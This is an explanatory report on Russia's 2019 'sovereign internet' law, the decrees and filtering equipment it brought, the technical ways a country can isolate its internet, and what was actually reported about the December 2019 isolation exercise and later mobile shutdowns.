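# Russia's tests of disconnecting its national internet

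## How Russia's internet connects to the world, and what cutting it off would mean

The Runet is the part of the internet on Russian territory and under Russian jurisdiction, though many Russian speakers use the word for everything online in their language. In 2019 Russia passed a law, widely called the "sovereign internet" law, that lets the state take central control of this network and requires the companies that run it to take part in exercises. Officials and journalists have since reported several tests of cutting the Runet off from the rest of the world, including one in December 2019 and another in June and July 2021. In later years, users in some regions lost their foreign connections, and since 2025 the authorities have repeatedly switched off mobile internet across much of the country.

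What stopped working differed a great deal from one event to the next, though headlines tend to say each time that Russia "turned off the internet". The differences are easiest to see by following a single request through the network.

### Two requests from one phone

Suppose someone in Samara opens a foreign news site on a phone. The phone has the site's name but needs its numerical address, so it queries a server in the Domain Name System (DNS), the distributed directory that turns names such as example.ru into addresses. *A taxonomy of internet shutdowns* (Björksten, 2022) notes that this server usually belongs to the user's provider. If it has no stored answer, it works down a hierarchy of other servers: a root server, which lists the servers for each ending such as .com or .ru, then a server for that ending, then the site's own DNS server. Some of these servers may be abroad.

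The request itself then goes by radio to a mast and into the operator's network. A network with its own number and its own policy on where to send traffic is called an autonomous system. The internet consists of tens of thousands of these, with no central operator. *Russian Internet Segment Architecture*, an analysis by the network-security company Qrator, counted 88,664 in 2019, of which 6,183 were Russian.

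The operator's routers use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to find a path to the foreign address. Each autonomous system announces to its neighbours which blocks of addresses (prefixes) it can reach. The neighbours add their own numbers to the announcement and pass it on, until distant networks have a usable path. The request can leave only if a Russian router has a path to the news site, and the page can come back only if foreign routers have a path to the phone's operator.

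Most operators have no line of their own to the news site's network, so they buy transit, which means paying another network to carry their traffic to the rest of the internet. Two networks can also agree to swap traffic directly, usually for free, but neither has to carry the other's traffic on to third parties. That is a business decision, not a technical one, according to Rutgers University's *Understanding Autonomous Systems*. In March 2022, the network-monitoring company ThousandEyes recorded a typical chain, in which the Russian carrier Rostelecom was announcing the addresses of a Russian customer, RSNet, to the foreign carriers Cogent, Level 3 and TeliaNet. The request crosses the border somewhere along such a chain, normally as light in an optical fibre.

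Foreign carriers can also cut their links to Russian networks. By May 2022 Cogent had lost its connections to eight networks registered in Russia, according to LACNIC's *How Is Russia Connected To The Wider Internet?* But ThousandEyes judged that no single carrier's departure would cut the country off.

Now the same user opens the site of a Russian bank. The query is for a name ending in .ru, and a Moscow organisation, MSK-IX, runs name servers for that ending. The mobile operator and the bank's network may well meet at an exchange point such as MSK-IX, where many networks connect and pass traffic directly to one another. According to Wikipedia's *Moscow Internet Exchange*, six Russian providers agreed to set up MSK-IX in 1995 to reduce delays and the expense of sending traffic abroad. The Internet Society, a non-profit that campaigns for an open internet, lists 32 active exchange points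 in Russia with a total of 595 members in its *IXP Tracker* (2026). Only 12 of the 66 population centres above 300,000 people have one, so the bank request may detour through another city, but it doesn't need to leave Russia.

That is why a country might be able to drop its foreign links and keep its domestic internet. Some Russian pages could still fail, though, because they may load scripts or security certificates from servers abroad.

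### Isolation, shutdown and filtering

Isolation, a shutdown or filtering can each stop a phone in Samara from loading a page. Isolation stops traffic between Russian and foreign networks while domestic traffic continues. A shutdown stops internet service for users in an area, wherever the sites they want are hosted. Filtering blocks or slows chosen sites, services or protocols while the connection stays up. Trying a VPN can help tell these apart, because a VPN sends all traffic through an encrypted tunnel to a server elsewhere, usually in another country.

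| | Isolation | Shutdown | Filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stops | Traffic across the border | Internet service in an area, often only on mobile networks | Chosen sites, services or protocols |
| Who has to act | Every network with a foreign link, or whoever controls the equipment on those links | The operators that serve the area | Operators under orders, or the regulator through its own equipment |
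| What a user notices | Russian sites load, foreign ones fail, and so does a VPN with a server abroad | Nothing loads, except perhaps sites on an official list | One app fails or crawls while others work; a VPN often restores it |
| What an outsider can measure | Probes from abroad go unanswered, traffic to foreign services collapses, BGP routes may vanish | Traffic from the area's operators falls | Little, without test software running inside the country |

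Russia's regulator, Roskomnadzor, has equipment known as TSPU in operators' networks that inspects and filters traffic and can redirect it.

Published counts rarely distinguish the three acts, so a figure for "Russian shutdowns" means little without the definition behind it. Internet Society's *Shutdown Trends from 2019 to 2025* (2026) defines shutdowns broadly, counting Russia's blocking of Facebook, Instagram and X, which began in February 2022, as one "shutdown" that had lasted 1,404 days by the end of 2025. A separate Internet Society briefing treats content blocking as "separate and distinct" from shutdowns. Björksten, writing for the digital-rights group Access Now, classifies blocking WhatsApp as a shutdown because people use it to talk to each other, but blocking Wikipedia as censorship. Internet Society's *Pulse Shutdown Tracker Methodology* sorts events by reach into national, regional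 and service blocking, with no category for a country whose domestic internet keeps working while disconnected from the rest of the world.

National shutdowns also tend to be much shorter than blocks. In the Internet Society's data, 83.1% of national shutdowns ended within a day, while the blocks still in force had a median age of more than 900 days. Its analysts say this is because governments use national shutdowns in acute moments, whereas blocks can become long-term censorship.

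Recent internet shutdowns in Russia can be hard to distinguish from isolation. Antoniuk (2026), in *Moscow faces internet disruptions as foreign leaders gather for summits*, reported that the digital ministry had warned of mobile internet restrictions in central Moscow from 27 to 29 October. Voice calls, Wi-Fi and sites on a government-approved whitelist, which includes banks, marketplaces and Russian social networks, would keep working. To someone using mobile data, this feels much like isolation, because their bank's app opens but a foreign newspaper's site does not. Unlike in isolation, however, Russian sites that are not on the list fail too, and someone at home on a fixed line may notice no change.

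Amnezia, a VPN provider that maps these disruptions, also finds that they hit mobile networks most often and that wired connections often keep working (Pedler, 2026, *Map shows scale of Russia's growing internet crackdown*). Amnezia has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells a remedy for the problem it measures. Some episodes last a few hours and others two or three days. The Irish Times' *‘Nothing works’* (2026) described Russians going back to cash and paper maps.

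It is hard to tell from abroad whether a country has isolated its internet or shut it down entirely. Iran, which has a domestic network built to run without the outside world, is the best recent example. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) combined internet-wide scans, BGP records and probes from five foreign cities, but could not observe the domestic network. When Iran cut its foreign traffic on 8 January 2026, it also took down the domestic network at first, according to *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026), which relied on reporting about conditions in the country for that detail. Probes from abroad would have gone unanswered even if the domestic network had stayed up. So when a Russian official reports that domestic services kept running during a test, only measurements from inside the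 country can confirm it.

Outside measurements can also overstate how many machines are online. After Iran restored its connections, scanners counted about 3.6 times as many Iranian machines online as before the cut. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka traced nearly all of the surplus to a device at the international gateway that was forging replies.

### Three ways to isolate a country

One way to cut Russia off is to withdraw BGP routes. If Russian networks stop announcing their prefixes to foreign neighbours, routers abroad soon have no path to Russia and can't return replies. A survey of censorship techniques published by the IETF, a body that sets internet standards, rates the effect of such a disconnection as "huge and absolute". Björksten notes that routing changes take time to spread from network to network, and that reversing them takes just as long. Anyone can see the withdrawal happen,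 because public collectors continuously record BGP announcements. During a coup attempt in Gabon in January 2019, about 75% of the country's address space disappeared from the routing tables, and the outage lasted 28 hours.

Another way is to leave the route announcements in place and drop the traffic. A router at the border can discard every packet for a given set of addresses, or inspection equipment can discard whatever its rules forbid. Iran has moved from withdrawing announcements towards dropping traffic. In its 2019 shutdown, the share of Iranian prefixes visible in BGP fell from 85.1% to 54.7%. In 2022 and 2026 it stayed between 80 and 88%, while the state company that runs the main gateway discarded the packets.

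Aceto and colleagues give the timing of Iran's shutdown on 8 January 2026. At 11:42 UTC the gateway company began withdrawing its routes for IPv6, the newer address system, which carried under 1% of inbound traffic. Traffic on the older system, IPv4, started to fall sharply at 16:30 and had almost ceased by 18:45, which took more than two hours even though the country has one dominant gateway. Restoration can be quicker. When Iran's second shutdown of the year ended on 26 May, after 86 days, reachability jumped in what looked like a single coordinated step.

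Dropping traffic also allows exceptions, which is presumably much of its appeal. Iran followed its January shutdown by letting approved services through and blocking most others. But this method only blocks traffic that passes through the point where packets are dropped. The Iranian hosting company ArvanCloud stayed reachable because about 98% of the observed paths to it ran through foreign sites and bypassed the gateway. SabaIdea, a video company, kept 5 of its 15 prefixes online through a foreign delivery network. Equipment that inspects each packet in almost real time can also degrade service for everybody, according to the IETF survey.

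The bluntest way to disconnect a country is to shut off its physical lines. Cutting a cable stops its traffic immediately, until someone repairs it. In Malawi in 2019, someone cut fibre lines with an axe while election results were coming in, and a fire at a telecoms centre in Abidjan in 2018 knocked out service for weeks. Powering down the equipment at the end of a line is less destructive and far easier to reverse. Either method has to cover every line, because BGP will shift traffic onto any link that was missed, for as long as that link can carry the load. Satellite connections have to be dealt with separately.

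The difficulty of disconnecting a country depends partly on how many organizations have to act. Iran can act through one company. Russia has more than 5,000 networks, some of which hold their own addresses and can change transit providers fairly easily, according to the Internet Society's *Russia's 'Sovereign Internet' Law* (2023). Getting them all to withdraw their routes on command would be very hard to coordinate. Dropping packets in equipment that the regulator already controls would require much less work from the operators. BGP records might then show nothing unusual, so normal routing data is only weak evidence that Russia did not run a test.

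### From a tabletop to the whole country

"Test", like "shutdown", is a loose term. A state can rehearse isolating its internet at five levels, and at each level it risks more and can learn more than at the one before.

1. In a discussion exercise, officials and operators talk through a scenario. They find out whether people know whom to call and whether the orders make sense. No traffic changes course.
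2. In an isolated test network, engineers build a small copy of the real thing and cut it off. This shows whether the equipment does what its makers promise. The copy lacks whatever dependencies its builders did not know about, and those are the ones most likely to cause trouble.
3. With a chosen segment, an operator cuts the foreign traffic of one part of its live network, perhaps at night. Real users are now involved, but few of them, and the rest of the network is there to fall back on.
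4. In a live region, everyone in an area loses foreign sites. Hidden dependencies start to surface in shops, banks and phones. Yet the region can still lean on servers elsewhere in Russia that have kept their own links to the world.
5. Only a cut across the whole country removes that support. Russia indicated in 2019 that it would attempt this in April of that year, according to the IETF survey.

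The length of a cut matters nearly as much as its size. A half-hour cut may go smoothly on stored DNS answers alone, while expired certificates or missed software updates would take days or weeks to cause problems. The mobile shutdowns since 2025 do not belong on this scale, despite their size, because shutting a network down does not test whether it would run without foreign links. The whitelist is a partial exception because it gives operators practice at keeping selected services running.

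### The Russian events by date

- May 2019: the president signs the "sovereign internet" law, which takes effect in November.
- December 2019: officials report an exercise under the law.
- June and July 2021: the press reports a further test of isolation.
- July 2023: the press reports a brief disconnection from the foreign internet.
- 27 February 2024: an outage leads some observers to suspect another test.
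- December 2024: users in Chechnya lose access to foreign sites for about a day, and VPNs do not help.
- 2025: mobile internet shutdowns spread, and the authorities introduce the whitelist.
- 15 September to 20 October 2026: Amnezia logs 80 disruptions in 36 regions.
- 27 to 29 October 2026: mobile restrictions cover central Moscow during two international summits.
- 23 November 2026: people in Moscow and St Petersburg report trouble with both mobile and home internet, with complaints peaking at around eight in the morning. Meduza's *Moscow and St. Petersburg residents report disruptions to mobile and home internet* (2026) gave the cause as unknown.

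## What the 2019 law and its decrees allow and require

The "sovereign internet" law, formally Federal Law 90-FZ, amends two older Russian laws, one on communications and one on information. *Sovereign Internet Law adopted* (Richter, 2019) reports that the State Duma (the lower house of parliament) passed it on 16 April 2019 and the upper house on 22 April. President Vladimir Putin signed it on 1 May. Most of it took effect on 1 November, but internet providers did not have to use the new national domain name system until 2021.

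The law left much of the detail to the government, the communications ministry, the Federal Security Service (FSB) and Roskomnadzor. JD Supra's *Sovereign Runet Law*, a lawyers' briefing, criticised it for offering general concepts instead of clear rules. Isavnin, writing on RIPE Labs, the site of Europe's internet address registry, counted more than ten government decrees, plus lower-level orders and instructions. Exact instructions for handling internet names and addresses were issued only after a little over two years. The government issued its first decree on centralised management in February 2020, two months after the December 2019 exercise, so operators rehearsed under incomplete rules.

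### Duties on the companies that run the network

The law applies to telecoms operators and anyone who owns an exchange point, a cross-border communication line, or an autonomous system number. It also applies to owners of "technological" networks, which serve sectors such as transport and energy and are not connected to the public network (CircleID, 2019). JD Supra also lists social networks, email providers and other services through which users communicate.

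Roskomnadzor keeps registers of the exchange points, the cross-border lines and the autonomous system numbers. For isolation, these registers may matter more than any of the equipment, because the state cannot cut every connection abroad without knowing where each one is. In 2020 it apparently had no complete list. Epifanova (2020), in *Deciphering Russia's "Sovereign Internet Law"*, a study for the German Council on Foreign Relations, found more than 40 providers on Russia's borders and noted that the authorities did not know about some of the crossing points. Owners of cross-border lines must now tell Roskomnadzor what each line is for and what facilities it has. Operators must also hand over diagrams of their networks, according to the Internet Society.

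The register of exchange points records where networks connect and is also a means of controlling which ones can. Providers are supposed to connect with one another at registered points, which must refuse networks that lack approval.

Every operator must install the TSPU, the state-controlled filtering equipment, and tell Roskomnadzor where it is. Roskomnadzor supplies the equipment free, and all the operator's traffic must pass through it, according to *Communications and Law* (2020), a review of the year's legislation by Kovalenko and Romanova, lawyers at the Russian firm Pepeliaev Group. Richter points out that blocking with this equipment needs no court order and that third parties cannot see how it happens.

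The national domain name system covers the endings .ru, .su and .рф (the Cyrillic abbreviation for "Russian Federation"). With a complete domestic copy of the directory, someone in Samara could look up a Russian bank without using a foreign server. Epifanova argues that such a system only makes sense for a country planning a long and complete isolation, but that seems too strong, because a country that feared being cut off by others would want the same thing. The domain name provisions are therefore weak evidence of whether Russia expected to disconnect itself or to be disconnected by others.

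Finally, when the network faces a threat, Roskomnadzor may take over its management and give all these companies binding instructions. Kovalenko and Romanova warned operators that the penalties for ignoring the law's requirements went as far as criminal prosecution. *Violation of the Rules of Centralised Management* (Russkevich, 2023) is a later law-journal article on this criminal liability.

### The annual exercises

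The law requires participation in exercises, and Decree 1316 of 12 October 2019 sets out the details. Exercises must take place at least once a year from 1 November 2019, according to a digest by Pepeliaev Group (2019). The participants are federal agencies, telecoms operators, communication services, and the owners of technological networks, exchange points and cross-border lines. Kovalenko and Romanova mention both scheduled and unscheduled exercises.

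The communications ministry drew up the arrangements. According to Meduza's *Internet isolation exercises to take place in Russia* (2019), they were approved by the FSB, the defence and emergencies ministries, and the Federal Service for Technical and Export Control, which handles information security.

The aims of the exercises in Pepeliaev Group's digest are to keep the network stable, secure and whole, and to practise restoring communications in an emergency. These aims are much broader than the isolation mentioned in Meduza's headline. Officials would seem to meet them if they spent a day discussing how to reconnect a flooded town. An annual exercise under the decree is therefore not evidence by itself that anyone cut a foreign link.

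In December 2024 Roskomnadzor's press service described the purpose of the exercises as confirming that "key foreign and Russian services" would stay available under deliberate outside interference, according to www1.ru's *Roskomnadzor* (2024). This is odd, because a real isolation would cut off foreign services first. Perhaps the regulator meant copies of foreign services on Russian servers, or spare routes to a few important ones. Either would be useful to practise, but neither is the same as running the country's internet without outside connections.

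### How a threat becomes an order

Decree 127 of 12 February 2020 first set out how centralised management would work. The Russian government amended it three times between 2021 and 2023, then replaced it with Decree 1667 of 27 October 2025, *On Approval of the Rules for Centralised Management of the Public Communications Network*. The new decree took effect on 1 March 2026 and runs until 1 March 2032.

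Roskomnadzor can use these powers against threats to the network's stability, security or integrity. The decree uses these words in ways that differ from their ordinary meanings.

| Threat to | What it covers | Examples in the decree | Can the TSPU be used in response? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | Breakdowns, overloads, natural and man-made disasters | People cannot reach the emergency services; a critical facility loses its connection | No, only to watch for the threat |
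| Security | Intrusions, attacks, and the spread of information that Russian law restricts | Hackers attack an operator's control system; users get round blocking; a hosting company is missing from the official register | Yes |
| Integrity | Networks that can no longer exchange traffic | Russian networks lose contact with those of a foreign state; one Russian region loses contact with other networks | Yes |

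Under paragraph 6, the digital ministry, Roskomnadzor and the FSB identify threats from monitoring, research and the results of exercises. The exercises therefore have a legal function beyond training. For example, if card payments fail during an exercise because a foreign server is out of reach, the agencies can report this as a threat, and Roskomnadzor enters it in an official list. Roskomnadzor can also add threats it has identified itself.

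An entry in the list is the legal basis for centralised management (paragraph 10). Roskomnadzor may then send instructions when it sees a need to respond. The procedure involves no court or parliamentary vote. Adding entries after a drill is a sensible way to learn from it, but the agencies taking part can also use drills to widen their own grounds for intervention.

For each listed threat, Roskomnadzor writes a response plan and agrees it with the ministry and the FSB. The plan must draw on the seven measures in paragraph 12:

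1. organisational and technical work to restore the network;
2. changing the routes that traffic takes;
3. providing backup lines and channels;
4. changing the configuration of network equipment;
5. using information-security tools;
6. warning the companies involved and the public;
7. preventive work, including work based on models of the threat.

The companies can read the plans through personal accounts on Roskomnadzor's website, but must request any restricted parts separately. Outsiders therefore know what kinds of measures a plan may contain, but not which routes Roskomnadzor would change or in what order. If a detailed procedure for isolating the Runet exists, it is most likely in a response plan.

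Before Roskomnadzor sends an instruction, it determines whether the operator can technically carry it out. Under paragraph 35, the regulator can simulate the instruction using data from its monitoring centre, ask the operator's designated contact, analyse readings from the TSPU and its compliance-checking equipment, or consult the information that network owners must file under the communications law. A simulation is an attractive substitute for a live test because it carries no risk to users, but, like a small test network, it misses any dependency that its builders did not know about.

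The instruction can be sent by any means that leaves proof of receipt, and paragraph 18 expressly allows the telephone. The operator must comply by the deadline it sets or notify Roskomnadzor that it cannot. Some orders may need no human contact, because paragraph 17 also provides for automatic communication between the operators' systems and the state's monitoring and management system.

An operator that believes the TSPU is damaging its network can file a claim. Roskomnadzor passes the claim within two working days to a commission whose members it appoints, and the commission has 20 working days to consider it.

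Paragraph 14 covers the most dangerous case, in which using the TSPU could disrupt the internet or stop it working. Roskomnadzor "may" refer the question to an expert commission, whose membership it agrees with the ministry and the FSB, but it doesn't have to. It could therefore go ahead without consulting anyone if it were in a hurry, which is presumably the situation the rule was written for.

Operators have a narrow right to send traffic around the TSPU. If the equipment fails so badly that traffic stops, an operator that has followed the operating requirements can bypass it after posting a notice in its account. If the equipment performs below its design specification or blocks something lawful, the operator must post a notice and wait for an instruction (paragraphs 36 to 38). Roskomnadzor has up to 24 hours to review the notice. This right would be little help during a deliberate isolation,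 because equipment that drops foreign traffic on command is working as its controller intends.

### Does Decree 1667 permit isolation?

Several reports said that the decree allows Russia to isolate its internet. According to www1.ru's *Manually*, Roskomnadzor would gain the right to block external channels and "even isolate RuNet from the rest of the world". The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *The Kremlin is preparing for digital isolation* (2025) said an interdepartmental commission would have the power to impose complete isolation. Ukraine is at war with Russia, and its agency's summary contains errors. It says the decree expires in 2033, but the decree itself and Digital Policy Alert's *Rules for centralised management of public communications network* both give 2032. It also gives the commission a decision that belongs to Roskomnadzor.

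Isolation is not among the seven measures. The decree mentions the loss of foreign connections only in paragraph 5, as a threat to the network's integrity that Roskomnadzor is supposed to counter. On a literal reading, isolation is an emergency to be remedied by rerouting and backup lines.

Paragraph 12 sets no limit on which routes or configurations Roskomnadzor can change. If Roskomnadzor listed a cyberattack from abroad as a threat to security, it could order every owner of a cross-border line to stop exchanging BGP routes with foreign neighbours, as a change of routes. It could also set the TSPU to drop packets with foreign addresses, under its power to manage that equipment. Paragraph 14 shows that the drafters expected that some uses of the TSPU could stop the internet. The decree therefore probably lets Roskomnadzor order isolation, although the reports were wrong to present this as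 one of its listed provisions.

Roskomnadzor's Order 224 of 31 July 2019 sets the routing rules for periods of centralised management. During these periods, according to Epifanova, operators may not send messages through networks outside Russia, and autonomous systems must exchange traffic at points that Roskomnadzor monitors.

The ban's effect depends on which messages it covers. If it covers only those between two users in Russia, it keeps domestic traffic from being routed abroad and doesn't affect access to foreign sites. If it also covers messages with only one user in Russia, it effectively isolates Russian users from the foreign internet. Kovalenko and Romanova summarise the routing rules as applying when the sender or the recipient is in Russia, which is the broader reading. But they also describe the law as minimising the transfer abroad of data that Russian users exchange with each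 other, which fits the narrower one. The narrower reading seems likelier, because one of the complaints behind the bill was that domestic traffic was being routed abroad.

In November 2025 the Duma member Alexei Chepa suggested that Russia could isolate its internet if foreigners interfered in the 2026 parliamentary elections. His colleague Sergei Boyarsky replied that the decree "merely updates" the 2019 rules (*After Expanding Online Control, Lawmaker Insists Russia Will Stay Connected*, The Moscow Times, 2025). The mobile operator Beeline said that nothing would change for its customers. Digital-rights advocates also played down the change, saying that Roskomnadzor already did most of this in practice.

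In Realnoe Vremya's *Russia tightens control over the internet*, Alexander Simonenko of the Russian cybersecurity company Xilant called the central control over routes and filtering that the decree allows inside the country a "much more tangible danger" than disconnection from abroad. The decree's text partly supports him, because it explicitly allows rerouting, while the power to isolate the network has to be inferred.

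### Defence against outsiders or control at home

The government presented the law as a defence. According to ICANN (2021), the US-based organisation that coordinates the global DNS, the bill's explanatory note cited the "aggressive nature" of the US National Cyber Strategy of September 2018 and called for measures to keep the Russian internet stable in the long term. Leonid Levin, who chaired the Duma's information committee, said the aim was to create a backup system that would keep the whole internet available to Russians whatever happened, not to close Russia off.

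Some of the worry was older than the US strategy. Officials disliked ICANN's American base, and they feared that foreign intelligence services could read or replace traffic that passed through other countries between two Russian networks. The Internet Governance Project's *A closer look at the sovereign Runet law* (2019) confirms that Russian traffic did take such routes in the early 2000s, when they were cheap, but describes how officials in the presidential administration then exploited the story.

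Critics rejected the defensive explanation. On the day of the signing, the news report *Putin signs controversial internet law* (2019) recorded the objection that vague wording would give the authorities new powers of censorship. Epifanova counted 13 main root servers, ten of them in the United States, and argued that even if Washington tampered with all ten, the other three and the many copies elsewhere would still direct users to Russian sites. She also argued that filtering would mainly affect ordinary users, since skilled attackers could get round it, and that steering traffic through fewer state-monitored points would give the authorities a potential "kill-switch".

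Her argument about the root servers is convincing, but it covers only one way of losing contact with the world. In 2022 Cogent and other foreign carriers disconnected some Russian networks. This fell far short of cutting the country off, but it showed that the withdrawal of foreign companies was a real risk for a government to prepare for.

The list of security threats in Decree 1667 is better evidence for the critics. Four of the eleven threats are things an adversary might plausibly do: break into control systems, launch cyberattacks, make government sites unavailable, or fake phone numbers on calls from abroad to spread false terrorist alerts. The other seven concern people and companies that break Russian rules, including by giving access to banned information, bypassing blocks, sending messages without identifying the user, selling uncertified communications equipment, and running a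 hosting company that is not on the register.

The range of threats was already broad before 2025. Richter noted in 2019 that the law did not define a threat to security and left the government to decide what counted as one. Within a year, the government had included censorship through Decree 127, which listed the spread of restricted information among the influences the network had to be secured against.

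The authorities could already switch the internet off before the law. They shut down mobile internet in Ingushetia for almost two weeks in October 2018, during protests over a land swap, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's Sovereign Internet Law Comes Into Force* (2019). The law added a way to decide centrally what passes through a working network. That can serve defence and censorship equally well, and the law's drafters may not have seen the two purposes as separate.

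### Who was supposed to pay

The bill came with a promise that it would require no federal spending. Isavnin calls this false and says it let the bill skip approval by the economics ministry. Federal spending followed, and the promise is hard to reconcile with a law under which the regulator gives every operator free filtering equipment.

Before the law, operators had been slow to install such equipment because they had to buy it themselves. Epifanova cites a BBC report from December 2018 that put the price of Roskomnadzor's new technology for blocking the messaging app Telegram at 20 billion roubles. The figure covers filtering but not the domain name system, the registers, the exercises or the operators' own work.

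Although operators received the equipment free, Kovalenko and Romanova listed other work that would require staff and money, including getting official approval for the people who install and maintain the TSPU, taking part in exercises, and checking that traffic followed the routing rules. Ilya Goryachev of the law firm Gorodissky & Partners also expected "substantial expenses", in DataGuidance's *Territorial internet law allows Roskomnadzor to "carry out centralised administration" of Runet* (2019). He thought the new routing could also reduce the amount of data leaving Russia, a commercial loss separate from equipment costs.

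## What officials and the press reported of the December 2019 exercise

Russian telecoms operators had taken part in government exercises for five years before the law made participation compulsory. In July 2014, a few months after Russia annexed Crimea, the National Security Council, the communications ministry and the FSB ran the first "digital exercises" for operators, according to Meduza's *A sovereign guardian* (2019). The exercises were then held almost every year.

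Participants disagreed about the purpose of the 2014 and 2015 exercises. Andrei Semerikov, who ran the large regional operator ER-Telecom, said in October 2015 that the authorities were finding out whether Russia could disconnect itself. Nikolai Nikiforov, then the communications minister, said they wanted to know whether the Runet would stay stable if Western countries cut it off. He had taken the same position a year earlier, in Interfax's *Runet must function safely, without isolation from other country segments* (2014), saying that Russia would build backup infrastructure and had no plan to restrict the flow of information in either direction.

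Semerikov's account deserves some weight, because the head of a company that size probably knew what the authorities were asking of operators, and he had little to gain by contradicting a minister. But he was describing the purpose of the test, and neither he nor Nikiforov gave details that would show an actual disconnection, such as which links operators closed and for how long.

After another round of exercises, in November 2016, the communications ministry published its first draft of a law on the Runet's "integrity" and "resilience". A former ministry employee told Meduza that Alexei Sokolov, a deputy minister, oversaw the drafting for several years. Sokolov had served in the FSB and then advised Nikolai Patrushev, the Security Council's secretary. In December 2019 he led the first exercise under the new law and announced its results, so most of what the public knows about the exercise's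 success comes from an official with a long personal stake in the policy.

### A postponed test and a two-week exercise

Naik's *Does the Internet Have an Off Switch?* describes Russia's original plan to disconnect from the global internet before 1 April 2019, with no announced date or duration. Security Affairs' *RuNet* reports that the plan was delayed. In the autumn the government announced that testing would begin after 1 November, according to the American Security Project's *RuNet Test May Presage Digital Iron Curtain*. By then the law requiring an annual exercise was in force.

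On 19 December the communications ministry announced that tests would take place in stages on 23 December and that ordinary users would not notice them. Its spokesman, Yevgeny Novikov, called the tests exploratory, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Plans 'Sovereign Internet' Tests to Combat External Threats* (2019).

Part of the exercise was apparently over before this announcement. The Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, citing the Russian business newspaper Vedomosti, reported that the work on energy infrastructure took place on 16 and 17 December. The state television channel Rossiya 24 said the tests had been running for two weeks, according to RFE/RL's *Russia Carries Out Drills To Ensure Internet 'Integrity'*. Sokolov spoke on television from a monitoring centre on 23 December, which seems to have been the final day, though many foreign readers apparently thought the whole exercise took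 place then.

The date of the energy work is not quite certain. Meduza's *Russian government begins Internet isolation exercises* (2019), published on 23 December, quotes Sokolov as telling the state news agency RIA Novosti that "today" the participants were working on threats to electrical power. Either that work continued into the final day or the remark was a week old when Meduza repeated it.

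UNIAN reported that the exercise took place in Moscow, Rostov, Vladimir and other cities. JAMnews' *Russian internet isolation exercises cause malfunction in airports*, drawing on the newspaper Novaya Gazeta, lists the state participants as the security service, the defence, interior and energy ministries, the National Guard, and the Federal Guard Service, which protects senior officials and runs the state's own network. Sokolov added the emergencies ministry. Internet providers and other Russian internet companies also took part, but the press coverage does not identify them. The providers' engineers would know whether anyone had altered a foreign link, and none of them described the exercise in that coverage.

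### What Sokolov said they rehearsed

Sokolov's remarks to the Russian news agencies describe four strands of work.

| Strand | What the participants examined | What it could reveal about isolation |
|---|---|---|
| Outside interference | Whether the internet would stay whole and secure under harmful influence from abroad | Potentially a lot, but officials published no method or measurements |
| Electrical power | Threats to the power sector | Whether a few facilities can manage without foreign links, if anyone cut those links |
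| Mobile subscribers | Whether an intruder could intercept data and texts, obtain personal details or locate a phone | Almost nothing |
| Emergency repairs | How well agencies worked together to repair networks after accidents and natural disasters | Nothing directly |

Only the first strand comes close to what the headlines described, and Sokolov described it vaguely. Security Affairs quotes a report by the state news agency TASS in which he refers to "external negative influences". That could mean a severed cable, an attack on DNS servers or a foreign carrier's decision to stop serving Russian customers. Officials could have studied any of these through a computer model or a discussion, and they could have covered the repairs strand in a meeting room.

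Sokolov also said that similar exercises would follow for transport, industry and other sectors. The December work therefore looks like the first part of a sector-by-sector programme, which is a sensible way to find hidden dependencies but falls far short of testing the whole network.

He concluded that both the authorities and the operators were, on the whole, ready to respond to threats. He did not say what would have counted as unready. The ministry planned to send the results to President Putin, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s Internet Is Ready for Isolation, Officials Say After Partial Shutdown* (2019).

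### Where the "disconnected" headline came from

Cimpanu (2019) reported on the technology site ZDNet that the Russian government had announced tests in which it "successfully disconnected the country from the worldwide internet". According to Cimpanu, the tests were meant to find out whether the Runet could work without the global DNS and the outside world. Security Affairs wrote of a "complete disconnection". Digital Watch's *Russia successfully ‘disconnected’ from the Internet* repeated the claim but noted that the news report gave no details of the tests. The CCDCOE, a cyber-defence centre linked to NATO, also repeats the claim in a reference work for lawyers, *Russia's sovereign internet (2019 onward)*, which says that Russia "unplugged" its network in December 2019.

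These four sources add little to one another. Digital Watch was summarising a news story, and none of the four quotes a Russian official saying the country had been cut off.

The ministry's own statement described a much smaller exercise. It said that the work was for research and that threats would be "worked out only on selected segments, stands, and training grounds", in UNIAN's translation. "Stands" is a literal translation of the Russian word for test benches, which are sets of equipment assembled for testing. A "training ground" here is a practice network where one team attacks and another defends. Meduza's summary places the exercises in "isolated facilities", and The Moscow Times places them on "specially designated networks".

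The confusion probably began when reporters mistook the exercise's scenario for something officials had done. The ministry had announced tests of how reliable the domestic network would be if the country were disconnected. A reporter working quickly from translated statements could easily turn "we tested what would happen if Russia were disconnected" into "Russia disconnected". The Moscow Times used the more cautious phrase "partial shutdown", but its article doesn't describe any service that officials shut down either.

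The authorities also lacked the tools to disconnect the national internet. Meduza reported on 19 December that the new rules could not yet be enforced in practice, that regulators had not written detailed instructions for the filtering equipment (TSPU), and that officials were testing it on real users only in the Urals, in a separate pilot. Without TSPU nationwide, Roskomnadzor would have had to coordinate thousands of networks manually, and the national domain name system was not due until 2021.

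Evidence from outside Russia points weakly the same way. The Internet Disruption Report for December 2019, a monthly review of outages around the world, covers Russia's "reported" disconnection test separately from the disruptions it lists as observed. A nationwide cut lasting more than a few minutes would have been hard to miss, since millions of people would have lost access to foreign sites during a working day, but a brief cut on part of one operator's network could have gone unnoticed.

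On the five-level scale of tests, the ministry's description fits a discussion exercise combined with work on isolated test networks. It could also fit the third level, because the ministry used the word "segments", and a segment can be part of a live network.

### Were energy facilities really cut off?

One outlet, UNIAN, did report a real disconnection. Citing Sokolov via Vedomosti, it wrote that on 16 and 17 December energy facilities "were disconnected from the World Wide Web, operating solely on Runet". In the terms used here, that description amounts to isolation of a few chosen sites for up to two days.

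There are reasons to doubt UNIAN's sentence about a cut-off, which paraphrases Vedomosti's report of what Sokolov said. UNIAN directly quotes him as saying only that participants were working on threats in the power sector, and Meduza's account of his remarks to RIA Novosti doesn't mention a cut-off either. When a paraphrase is more dramatic than the quotation beside it, the difference is often a journalist's inference.

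But the report doesn't contradict the ministry's account. If the "selected segments" included the office networks of two or three power companies, Sokolov could truthfully have said both that facilities ran on the Runet alone and that the public noticed nothing. Such a test would also have been fairly easy, because a power company can block foreign addresses where its network meets its provider's, without Roskomnadzor's help or any change to the country's BGP routes.

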